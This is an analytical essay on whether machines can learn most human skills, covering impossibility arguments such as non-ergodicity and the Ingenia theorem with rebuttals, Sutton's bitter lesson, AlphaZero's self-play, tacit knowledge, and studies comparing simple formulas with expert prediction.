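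*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) relies heavily on non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Its example of a non-ergodic process comes from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of many players grows by about 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as he loses, and a win followed by a loss multiplies his wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. If every player starts with £100, the typical player has 52p after 100 rounds, but the average is about £13,000 because a few players win enormous amounts.

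They also argue that machine learning depends on new cases coming from the same distribution as the training data. If people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, the future will always contain cases from outside that distribution, so good performance on past data does not guarantee good performance in the future. This argument turns Gigerenzer's stable-world principle into a claim of impossibility.

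The lack of a guarantee that a non-ergodic process can be modelled does not show that modelling it is impossible. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet a two-line program models it perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems, which lack its regularity. Their argument then depends on the absence of regularity rather than on non-ergodicity, and how much regularity a human skill contains has to be determined skill by skill. In 2009 the number of flu patients departed from past patterns, but ARGO still tracked it by adjusting its weights every week.

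Jonathan Simon (2023), a philosopher at the Université de Montréal, asks what it means for people to "cope" with a complex system such as a hurricane or the stock market. Our best tools for coping with hurricanes are computer models, which are flawed. If such approximations count as coping, a machine can cope by using the same ones. If they don't, people can't cope either. Landgrebe and Smith answer, in effect, that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. That description seems odd, since hundreds of millions of years of evolution and about two decades of upbringing prepare the brain.

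Simon also distinguishes copying a particular brain from building something of the same general type. Models can generate realistic hurricanes, though none can predict to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land. Similarly, a machine could have human-level intelligence without duplicating anyone's mind. This distinction greatly weakens Landgrebe and Smith's argument about brain simulation. They accept that the mind is entirely physical, but point out that an exact simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, which nobody can measure. That would rule out copying a brain particle by particle, but it has no bearing on programs that predict flu or write software.

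Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail if examiners keep renewing their tests with material held back from training. They argue that machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training data. They have good reason to distrust public tests. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model repairs real software, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. When SWE-bench Pro, which drew on code that was not publicly available, was released in 2025, leading models scored roughly 23% on it, while comparable models were scoring above 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that some of the drop reflects harder tasks, but a machine that could not handle unfamiliar material at all would have scored close to zero.

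### Deciding what is relevant

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) extend Dreyfus's worry about relevance to all living things, including bacteria. They argue that an organism lives in a "large world", where most problems are ill-defined and there is no end to what might matter. Before it can solve a problem, it has to work out what the problem is and which features of its surroundings are relevant. An algorithm runs in a "small world" of symbols and operations that somebody has fixed in advance, so its problem has already been framed when it starts.

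According to this argument, another algorithm could not do the framing. To search for the relevant features, a program would need a defined set of candidates, and nobody can list everything that might turn out to matter. Nor can the programmer define relevance in general, because the things that are relevant in different situations have no property in common. The search for a good frame is also a new problem that needs its own frame, and so on without end. Organisms plainly do find out what is relevant, so on this view they must do it by some means other than an algorithm.

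This is also a problem for Gigerenzer. The managers who counted customers as inactive after nine months without a purchase had already decided to look at the date of the last purchase. Jaeger and colleagues make the general point that people can use a heuristic to decide what to ignore, but somebody must first recognise which heuristic fits the situation.

Their own explanation starts from goals. An organism must keep rebuilding itself or die, so things matter to it. Sugar is good for a bacterium and a toxin is bad for it, whether or not anyone is watching, while a machine has only the goals people give it.

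The regress argument would apply to organisms too, however, since they could not choose a frame either if doing so always required an earlier one. A bacterium swimming towards sugar avoids the regress because it inherited its frame. Jaeger and colleagues attribute this habit to "endless runs of trial-and-error" over countless generations. Trial and error is a form of search, which computers can do too. Jaeger and colleagues would object that evolution creates new possibilities, whereas a program searches a space defined in advance. That may be true of the whole history of life, but a machine does not have to repeat that history to pick out what matters in a patient's notes.

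They also concede that algorithms can mimic or emulate the process. They say their argument is about incompleteness and concludes that some "semantic residue" will always escape formal treatment. They don't say how large this residue is, so it might ruin a machine's performance at some task or make no measurable difference. People are limited too, so plenty must also escape them. The remaining claim is about how organisms come to care about things. It may be true, but a chess program can win without caring whether it does.

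### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thinking is a form of computation, and even that every step of it is tractable. But they deny that anyone could feasibly find the right program by learning from examples of human behaviour.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can sample situations paired with what people did in them, without error or bias, and can use any learning method, including those not yet invented. The paper assumes that a computation produced the behaviour, so a suitable program must exist. It calls Ingenia's task AI-by-Learning.

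A situation s is a string of n bits. Out of the set B of all possible behaviours, people might display those in a smaller set B_s when they are in situation s. A program that chose behaviours at random would therefore look human with probability |B_s|/|B|. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some given limit, that does slightly better:

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d. Suppose the behaviour is a yes or a no, situations are 100 bits long (n = 100), and d is 2. The margin is then 1/100², so a program that was right 50.01% of the time would pass. Ingenia's probability of success can also be small, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 over some fixed power of n.

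The theorem is that no efficient method can do this. The proof relies on a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of samples of n-bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length predicts them noticeably better than chance. The task is to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so far apart. An efficient solution would also give efficient solutions to thousands of notoriously difficult problems, and nearly all computer scientists believe that no such solutions exist.

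Now suppose that Ingenia did have an efficient learning method. Anyone could then use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give the method samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh samples and count the correct predictions.
3. Repeat this a moderate number of times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

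If a perfect program exists, Ingenia's method will very probably find a program that beats chance. If none exists, no program can beat chance by more than a negligible amount. The procedure therefore almost always gives the correct answer, and it is efficient. But Perfect-vs-Chance has no efficient solution, so Ingenia's method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI engineers produce in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong about human behaviour in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They apply the same conclusion to single capacities, such as language, reasoning and perception, because each has to deal with an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that engineers could not build a mind piece by piece, because an efficient way to make the pieces and fit them together would be an efficient way to make the whole.

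Even if all of this were right and machines could not imitate people, they might still outperform them. For example, a program that diagnosed diseases better than any doctor would fail Ingenia's test because it would often say things that no doctor would say.

The test is also so easy that existing systems appear to pass it. A language model predicting the next token in a text it has never seen is right far more often than one time in 50,000. Van Rooij and colleagues insist that today's systems fail even this test, and that they stop resembling people when tested rigorously. They can also reply that the theorem describes what happens as situations grow longer, so success at one length does not refute it. But then the theorem doesn't indicate the length at which machines should start to fail.

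### Hard in general, easy in particular

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, finds a more basic flaw in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. They introduce AI-by-Learning with samples of human behaviour, but their proof requires the learning method to work on any samples that Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which can follow almost any pattern. A method might learn human behaviour very well and still be useless on those samples. The proof therefore shows only that no efficient method can learn *every* pattern that an efficient program could produce, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

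Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so Guerzhoy can replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, and leave the rest of the proof unchanged. The proof would then "prove" that learning to sort these photographs is intractable, although a neural network learned to sort them well in 2012. It would equally "prove" that no machine could learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

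Guerzhoy compares the mistake to a confusion about SAT, the best-known NP-hard problem. SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 combinations, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. But 2-SAT, the version in which every condition involves at most two variables, is easy to solve.

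Suppose a dinner party has four conditions. Ann or Ben must come. If Ann comes, Cat must come. If Ben comes, Cat must come. Ann and Cat cannot both come. If Ann comes, Cat must come too, which the last condition forbids, so Ann has to stay at home. Then Ben must come, and therefore Cat, and all four conditions hold. Each step followed without guessing, because in a condition about two people, a decision about one either satisfies the condition or settles what the other must do. For 100 guests we would follow at most 200 such chains, two for each guest. A condition about three people, such as "Ann, Ben or Cat must come", can still leave a choice between Ben and Cat after we decide that Ann stays at home. With many such conditions, the possible combinations of choices multiply.

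To show that a *particular* problem is hard, one has to show that it lacks the kind of structure that makes 2-SAT easy. Someone who knew only that SAT is NP-hard might wrongly conclude that the dinner party problem is hopeless. Human behaviour is full of structure. Chess players make legal moves, speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences, and the scenes people look at have regularities. Van Rooij and colleagues restrict the samples in their proof only by requiring that an efficient program be able to generate them. Guerzhoy replies that this excludes too little, since an efficient program can also generate gibberish that no person would utter. He argues that they have not shown human behaviour to be unlearnable, but he does not claim that it is learnable.

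People solve many NP-hard problems every day. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the website gwern.net, reports exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 cities, found by 2007, that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Training neural networks is another example. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with just two hidden units and one output unit can fit a given set of examples perfectly. Engineers can still train networks with billions of adjustable numbers because they rarely need a perfect fit and their data are not the worst case. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) concludes from the 1992 proof only that, even if a network could represent a skill, we have no general reason to expect training to find the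 right settings.

In a later article, van Rooij and Olivia Guest, another of the theorem's authors, make a different argument, warning psychologists against using AI systems as theories of the mind. A Radboud University news item reports that they compare these systems to tide tables, which predicted high and low water long before anyone knew what caused the tides. The comparison is a good argument against mistaking prediction for explanation, but it does not repair the theorem. It also hardly supports the idea that machines perform badly, since a tide table predicts the tides much better than a person looking at the sea.

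### What "no free lunch" theorems imply

People who doubt that machines can learn general skills sometimes cite the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning, which concern a learner's average performance over all possible patterns. Suppose that a task has eight possible inputs, each with the answer yes or no, and that a learner has seen the answers to six. There are four ways to fill in the other two. If all four are equally likely, a guess about either input is right half the time, whether it comes from a neural network, a simple rule or a coin toss. The six known answers don't help, because any pattern in them is as likely to break at the next input as to continue.

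The theorems apply to any learner, so they give people no advantage over machines. A child learning to talk would also do no better than chance, averaged over all possible worlds. Children learn to talk because languages in the actual world have regularities and children's inductive bias suits those regularities.

Machines can have a suitable inductive bias too. Networks that sort photographs often start by applying the same small filters to every part of the picture, since an edge or an eye looks much the same wherever it appears. This assumption makes natural images much easier to learn, but it would not help if pictures were random dots. Guerzhoy notes that some good model exists for any computable function. The theorems do not settle whether, in our world, there is a bias that would let a machine learn everything people can do, or whether anyone would find it.

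They do rule out a learner that is good at everything, so anyone who predicts that one method will master all skills has to explain why those skills share enough structure for one inductive bias to suit them all.

### The missing proofs

Optimists also cite a theorem, proved in 1989 by George Cybenko and separately by Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. It shows that a large enough neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as anyone likes. Landgrebe and Smith are right that this proves less than it seems to. The theorem guarantees that suitable settings for the network exist, but not that training on a finite amount of data will find them. It also applies to a skill only if the skill is a fixed function, so that the right response to a given input never changes.

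Some things cannot be learned, so no theorem could show that everything is learnable. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) cites *Learnability can be undecidable* (2019), in which Shai Ben-David and colleagues constructed a learning problem about infinite sets. Whether a learner could succeed at it can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics. Hash functions, which are used in cryptography, are a more practical example. A hash function scrambles a message into a short code, and if cryptographers' usual assumptions hold, no efficient learner can work out a good hash function from examples of messages and their codes.

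Guerzhoy doubts that repairing the Ingenia theorem with something like hash functions would lead anywhere interesting. Computing a hash function is part of human behaviour, because a patient person can do it with pencil and paper, but that person is following published instructions that a machine can also follow. Given only examples of inputs and outputs, neither the person nor the machine could work out the function.

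A proof that machines cannot match a human skill would have to concern something people learn from experience and show that no machine could feasibly learn to do it as well. Nobody has given such a proof for any named skill. It would need a mathematical definition of doing the skill well, and no such definition exists for judging character or comforting a friend.

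## The case that most human skills yield to computation

People who expect machines to learn most human skills argue mainly from history, because no theorem shows that machines can. The best-known version of this argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. He found that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a wide margin.

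In his account, researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a task into a program. This helped at first, and they found it satisfying, but progress levelled off. Each time, someone overtook them with a simpler method that used far more computation, usually for search or learning. The lesson is bitter because researchers had wanted the losing approach to succeed.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to plan as if they will always have today's computers. On a fixed computer, adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But if the price of computation halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten. A program that searches or learns can use all of that additional computation, whereas a hand-written rule doesn't improve with it.

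One of his examples is speech recognition. In the 1970s DARPA, a research agency of the US military, sponsored a competition in which many entrants relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical models that did much more computation, and they won. In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs that searched for edges or simple solid shapes, and later replaced them with neural networks that learn which features to detect. The networks still contain a little human knowledge, but only as an inductive bias, a built-in assumption that suits nearly every picture.

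Sutton and Dreyfus both think that what skilled people know is far too complex for anyone to write down. Dreyfus took this as a reason to doubt that computers could have the skill. Sutton concludes that researchers should stop trying to write the knowledge down and instead build programs that can discover the complexity.

### Chess, Go and language

In December 2001 Timothy B. Lee, now a technology journalist, and two fellow students showed their professor a chess program on a laptop, and it checkmated him. Lee describes it in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. The program listed every possible sequence of four moves, about 1.5 million from a typical position. It scored each final position by counting pieces, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook and so on. Then it worked backwards, assuming each side would always choose its best move.

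Suppose White can play A or B. Black's two replies to A lead to scores of +5 and −4 for White, and the two replies to B lead to +1 and 0. Black would answer A with the reply worth −4 and B with the reply worth 0, so the program plays B.

In chess, search replaced the human skill of looking ahead, but programs still judged the final positions using values that people had worked out. As a reader of Understanding AI pointed out, nothing in the rules of chess makes a rook worth five points. Players arrived at that figure through long experience, and programmers copied it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined search on a huge scale with a much more elaborate formula for judging positions, which people had also designed. Many chess researchers were dismayed, and Sutton recalls them objecting that brute force was not a general strategy or the way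 people played.

For nearly 20 years, Go seemed to be a skill that computation could not match. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, and counting stones is a poor guide to who is winning. In the 1980s and 1990s, even beginners could beat the best programs. AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, learned to judge positions by training on human games and then on games against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, trained without any human games, and after three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee Sedol.

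AlphaZero extended this method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it had no knowledge of the games beyond their rules. Its neural network takes in a position and produces two things: a probability for each move, and a value v between −1 (certain loss) and 1 (certain win). Training repeats a simple cycle:

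1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, using the network to decide which lines deserve attention and who is ahead at the end of them.
2. The game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. A fixed procedure adjusts the network so that v moves closer to z, and so that its move probabilities move closer to the choices that the search made.

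If the network valued a position at v = 0.4 and the player went on to lose (z = −1), the squared error (z − v)² is 1.96, and the adjustment reduces it slightly. The network also learns from the moves that the search finds, which are usually better than its own first guess, and a stronger network then makes the next search better. This lets the network improve without anyone specifying what a rook is worth.

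AlphaZero needed about 20 million games of chess, played in roughly four hours, to surpass human level, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. AlphaZero's skill was also narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the same method learned all three games, but a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

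A single language model can translate, summarise and write code. Language models replaced hand-written grammars and dictionaries with training on one task, predicting the next token in a text. In 2020 OpenAI found that larger models predicted better, and that design details such as the number of layers made little difference over a wide range. Sutton would have expected scale to matter more than ingenuity. Two years later DeepMind found that each doubling of a model's size calls for a doubling of its training data.

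Language models are an awkward example for Sutton, whose essay doesn't discuss them, because of the text they are trained on. He wanted systems that discover things as people do, "not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on books and websites contains a great deal of what people have discovered. Programmers didn't write that knowledge in as rules, but they could rely on a general method and large amounts of computation only because millions of people had already written the text.

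### Knowing more than we can tell

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge by observing that we can know more than we can tell. Economists later used his remark to explain why computers had taken over some tasks but not others. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane divided work into routine tasks, which a programmer can spell out as rules, and non-routine tasks, such as solving problems and complex communication. They expected computers to replace people in routine tasks and help them with non-routine ones.

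It was sensible to think that hand-written software could not reproduce a skill that experts could not explain. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, call this barrier Polanyi's paradox and explain how machine learning gets around it. The programmer no longer has to describe how an expert gets from what she sees to what she decides, because the machine infers the connection from examples of both.

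A livestock judge may be able to grade a cow at a glance without being able to explain how. A programmer who interviewed her would get a few vague rules. A machine learning system needs no explanation, only photographs of several thousand cows and the grade she gave each one. It learns from these examples, as a spam filter does, until its grades agree with hers, including on cows it has not seen before.

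A machine trained in this way learns the judge's mistakes along with her skill. It may still do slightly better than she does because it is more consistent. To do much better, it needs a different target. If the farm also records how much milk each cow later gives, the machine can learn to predict the milk directly, using the judge's grades as one more piece of evidence. Polanyi's paradox therefore doesn't prevent a skill from being automated once someone can record the situations and the results. It still hinders automation somewhat where nobody can record the results, or where people disagree about what a good result is.

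### How to turn a skill into a training problem

Developers of language models combine imitation with the kind of practice that AlphaZero had. Suppose a company wants a program that answers customers' complaints, a task with no winner and no rule book. The developers could proceed as follows:

1. **Imitate examples.** They collect past complaints with the replies that good employees wrote, and train a language model to predict those replies token by token. The model now writes passable replies in the employees' style.
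2. **Define a scoring rule.** They show people pairs of replies to the same complaint and ask which is better. A second model learns to give each reply a score that fits these choices. If reply A scores a and reply B scores b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). A lead of one point, for example, means a 73% chance.
3. **Generate attempts.** The first model writes several different replies to each complaint, which is possible because it chooses each token partly at random.
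4. **Reinforce the better ones.** The second model scores the replies. If four of them score 3, 2, 1 and 0, the average is 1.5. A fixed procedure then makes the choices behind the first two replies more probable and the choices behind the last two less probable, with the biggest changes for the replies furthest from the average.

The developers then repeat the last two steps many thousands of times. For a task such as arithmetic or programming, they can skip the second model and check the answers directly.

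The formula in the second step has the same form as the chess rating formula, which also turns a series of comparisons into a number. Lee gave Stockfish, then the highest-rated chess program, a rating of 3545 and Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, 2839. With a rating gap of 706, Carlsen could expect to score fewer than two points in a hundred games against Stockfish, counting a draw as half a point.

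People supply the data in the first step, but in the third the machine makes its own. Nobody had a collection of 20 million games played at AlphaZero's level before it trained, and it did not need one. This weakens the "large data sets" half of the claim. How much data a task has depends partly on what someone is willing to build, so a defender can't classify a skill as safe just because nobody has yet collected examples of it. The usable version of the claim survives because it already allows for machines that generate options and score them, but it now depends almost entirely on the scoring rule.

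Optimists are right that developers can also create a scoring rule, as in the complaints example, but such a rule is less trustworthy than checkmate. The second model only approximates what people prefer. People may also prefer a charming reply that gets the refund policy wrong, and training would then reinforce charm. The more attempts the first model makes, the more likely it is to find replies that score well for bad reasons.

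### What experts have learned

Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* draws on research into human experts, which describes their skill in terms that make it look easier to copy. Sotala divides expertise into two parts. The first is mental representations, the learned patterns experts use to recognize a situation and to know what to notice and what usually works. The second is mental simulation, in which experts imagine how a situation came about or what would follow from an action.

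One of his examples comes from the psychologist Gary Klein. A fire lieutenant and his crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire inside a house, with little effect. He felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out shortly before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. He first credited extrasensory perception, but in a later interview he recalled that the room had been too hot for a small kitchen fire and too quiet for a fire that hot. He had noticed that the scene didn't match the fires he knew, without knowing which details he was comparing.

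If this is what intuition consists of, it is impressive pattern recognition, and machine learning systems also learn which features of a situation matter. Mental simulation seems even less likely to remain a human speciality. Klein found that people's simulations seldom involve more than about three causes and six steps, which he thought might reflect the limits of working memory. Computer models can have thousands of variables. Extra variables don't always help, as the simple flu rule showed. Sotala also describes a professor who predicted Poland's transition to a market economy fairly well using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. But the professor missed the government's caution about closing unproductive factories. A person or a machine with an explicit model could add that as a fourth variable and try again.

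Sotala also reports what experts need to become good at their jobs. Daniel Kahneman and Klein, who had long disagreed about the value of intuition, agreed that it can be trusted only where reliable cues exist and people get long practice with quick, clear feedback. This fits well with a 1992 survey of research on professions, which found that weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters perform well, while psychiatrists, parole officers, personnel selectors and stockbrokers perform badly.

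These are nearly the same conditions that machines need. Defenders of the claim point to hiring and parole, where data are poor and the world is unstable, but people don't seem to have much skill there either. Some skills that machines can't learn for lack of feedback may be ones that people only believe they have. That leaves a smaller group of abilities, such as calming a frightened child, that people clearly have despite getting little feedback. These abilities may come from evolution rather than practice.

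A field that seems to lack reliable cues may have some that nobody has found yet. Weather forecasting was largely guesswork until meteorologists worked out what to measure. Sotala expects better pattern recognition to reveal such cues in other fields, perhaps including the behaviour of individual people. This is a fair reply to Gigerenzer, who treats uncertainty as a property of the task, but it is speculative, because some fields may remain unpredictable for everyone.

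### What machine victories reveal about people

Steve Newman (2025), in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, suggests that when a computer wins at something, we should often conclude that people are bad at it, though the usual conclusion is that computers are good at it. His clearest example is multiplication, an easy task that people did not evolve to do. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes a few million very simple operations. A person would need weeks and would almost certainly make mistakes, while the processor in a cheap phone can do more such multiplications in a second than a person could in a lifetime.

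Chess is a less extreme case. Deep Blue needed those 480 special chips to win its match, with two wins, three draws and a loss. Newman infers that brains are reasonably well suited to chess, because judging a position means recognising patterns, but that they eventually lose because they are bad at exploring thousands of lines of play. He thinks engines pulled far ahead once they combined their speed with neural networks that evaluated positions better.

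Newman expects that human ability is rarely the limit of what is possible. Evolution shaped brains for making simple tools and living in groups, and built them from slow, energy-hungry cells inside a skull that must pass through a birth canal. It would be a strange coincidence if the result were also close to the best possible mind for running a laboratory. Newman accepts that people might be near the limit in some areas, but he sees no evidence for it. His argument is a good reason not to assume that a skill has no room for improvement beyond the human level, but it doesn't show how much room any particular skill has.

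Newman's rule is as easy to abuse as the claim, since after any machine victory someone can say that people were never much good at the task. Both are testable only if they specify the skills in advance. Newman notes that his rule more or less restates Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. The paradox does predict which skills should be the last to yield to computation, namely those that evolved over the longest time.

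### Hand-picked examples

Sutton's examples may have been exceptionally favourable, because all of them came with a scoring rule. A game has a winner, a recording has a correct transcript, and a photograph of a cat either has the label "cat" or doesn't. He lists no tasks on which decades of growing computation achieved little. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) accepts the bitter lesson but limits it to problems that are well suited to search and learning, or nearly so. With that limit, the lesson fits the claim and nearly repeats it.

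One reply is that few people could tell in advance which problems were suited to computation. The specialists in speech and vision knew their subjects better than anyone, and many of them expected methods built on human knowledge to win. Autor, Levy and Murnane provide a fairer test, because they chose their categories before seeing the results. They classed complex communication as work beyond the reach of computers, and language models now do a good deal of it. That refutes the idea that tacit knowledge kept such work out of reach, although it doesn't show that machines do the work better than people.

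Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to survey tasks more systematically by having online workers rate 2,069 work activities, from 1 to 5, on 23 statements about how well each suited machine learning. The statements covered, among other things, whether the results can be measured well enough for a machine to learn from them. Occupations scored 3.47 on average, ranging from 2.78 for massage therapists to 3.9 for concierges. Most occupations included some suitable tasks, but few if any consisted entirely of them. The ratings describe the methods of 2018, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues said the ratings would need updating. Still, the results suggest that the bitter lesson applies to parts of jobs sooner than to whole jobs.

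### The world is not a chessboard

Lee, whose student program beat his professor, thinks people have drawn the wrong lessons from chess about the rest of life. A chess program can look ahead because the rules are simple and it can see the whole board, but someone launching a product has to build it and try to sell it to find out whether customers want it. Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials while looking for a good light bulb filament. At an hour per test, matching AlphaZero's 20 million games would take over 2,000 years.

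He also expects machines to level off near human performance on many tasks, because they will run out of knowledge to absorb. A physics student who reaches the frontier of her subject after 20 textbooks will not become superhuman by reading 180 more. And much valuable knowledge is in the heads and private files of people in particular trades, not in textbooks.

The reader who commented on the rook's value answered that chess is also far too large to search completely, so programs succeed by learning which lines to ignore, and might do the same elsewhere. That is right about chess. The reader also suggested that the physical world is a game with simple rules, but this doesn't help much, because a program can play a game of chess to the end in a fraction of a second and nobody can do that with a product launch. Sotala similarly says that a machine can simulate games perfectly, while its simulations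 of social life are only as good as its existing understanding of people. He adds that recorded conversations offer a partial substitute, because a machine can predict what someone will say next and check its prediction against the recording.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave Lee another answer, saying that a more intelligent designer can choose designs that need less testing, much as Lego bricks click together without anyone measuring them. This seems plausible for some inventions, although Bostrom gave no real example.

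Lee's argument about feedback is the best of these objections, but slow feedback limits people as much as machines. An entrepreneur gets only a handful of launches in a career, and Edison also had to test his filaments one by one. This explains why machines might not pull far ahead of people as they did at chess, but it gives no reason to expect people to stay ahead. Lee himself thinks it entirely possible that AI will eventually surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks. His argument about textbooks applies to machines that only imitate. AlphaGo Zero learned without studying any human games, and machines have since gone beyond what people knew in parts of mathematics, where they can check their own answers.

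A long run of successes can end. Newman could not tell whether recent progress came from steadily improving judgement or from a single breakthrough that developers were still exploiting. In the second case, it might take many years for another breakthrough to let machines do tasks such as bringing up children. Sutton's lesson also depends on computation continuing to get cheaper. He writes that the extra computing power arrives only slightly after a typical research project ends, but also that Go took 20 years longer than chess. No failure could count against a timetable that loose, because any skill machines still lack may only require better computers. Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion would be easier to prove wrong.

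## Whether machines need large data sets

Before electronic computers existed, psychologists already had evidence against the claim that, unless a task has many options, machines need large data sets to outperform people. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people released on parole from three Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts, such as a prisoner's age, crime and earlier offences, that experts considered good or bad signs, and counted the signs for each prisoner. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the psychiatrists were slightly better than Burgess's count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and that they left many cases undecided.

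Burgess built his tally by taking the signs from expert opinion and giving each the same weight, so he needed the 3,000 cases only to test it.

### Simple formulas against experts

By 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed this research in a book, there were about 20 such comparisons. Grove and Meehl count every one as a tie or a win for the formula. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students. They interviewed each student and had test scores, school records, a personality inventory and an eight-page form about the student's life. A formula that used only one aptitude score and the student's high school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades somewhat better.

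A 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia tested a scale that predicted outcomes by adding up 30 weighted ratings, some as vague as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" character. The weights came from judgement and earlier studies, not from the patients being assessed. Psychiatric staff made their forecasts at a conference before treatment. The scale put about 81% of the 343 patients in the correct one of five outcome categories, while the staff did so for about 45%.

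*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts. An early report of the same data, by Grove and Meehl, counted a study as a tie unless the gap was at least as big as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. Formulas were more accurate in 64 studies, experts were more accurate in 8, and 64 were ties. (The final count was 63, 8 and 65.) In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used, and more. The eight studies in which experts did better had nothing obvious in common, so they don't point to a field where experts are reliably more accurate.

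Grove and Meehl would count ties as wins for the formula because it is cheaper. That is reasonable for a hospital choosing a method, but costing less doesn't make the formula more skilled. Without the ties, formulas clearly outperformed experts in a little under half of the studies. A second meta-analysis, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners and also found formulas only somewhat more accurate. Formulas achieve this modest advantage with very little data and no search.

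### Three cues and equal weights

Most of these formulas are linear models, which multiply each cue by a weight and add up the results. Statisticians usually choose the weights that best fit past cases, which takes data. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) examined "improper" models, whose weights are chosen in some other way, such as by intuition, at random or by making them all equal.

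One of his cases was admission to graduate study in psychology at the University of Oregon. The case had three cues: a test score, an undergraduate grade average, and a rating of how selective the applicant's college was. A test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 are on different scales and can't sensibly be added, so the method first turns each cue into a standard score. This is how many standard deviations the cue lies above or below the average, where a standard deviation measures the typical distance from the average. Suppose the averages for the three cues are 650, 3.5 and 3, in that order, with standard deviations of 100, 0.2 and 1.

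| Applicant | Test | Grades | College | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 750, or +1.0 | 3.3, or −1.0 | 4, or +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Tom | 680, or +0.3 | 3.7, or +1.0 | 3, or 0 | +1.3 |

Equal weights favour Tom. Doubling the weight on the test would put Maria ahead, by 2.0 to 1.6, so the weights matter for close decisions. Over a whole pool of applicants, they matter much less than one would think. With two unrelated cues x and y, the results of the formulas x + 2y and 2x + y have a correlation of 0.80, even though the weights are reversed.

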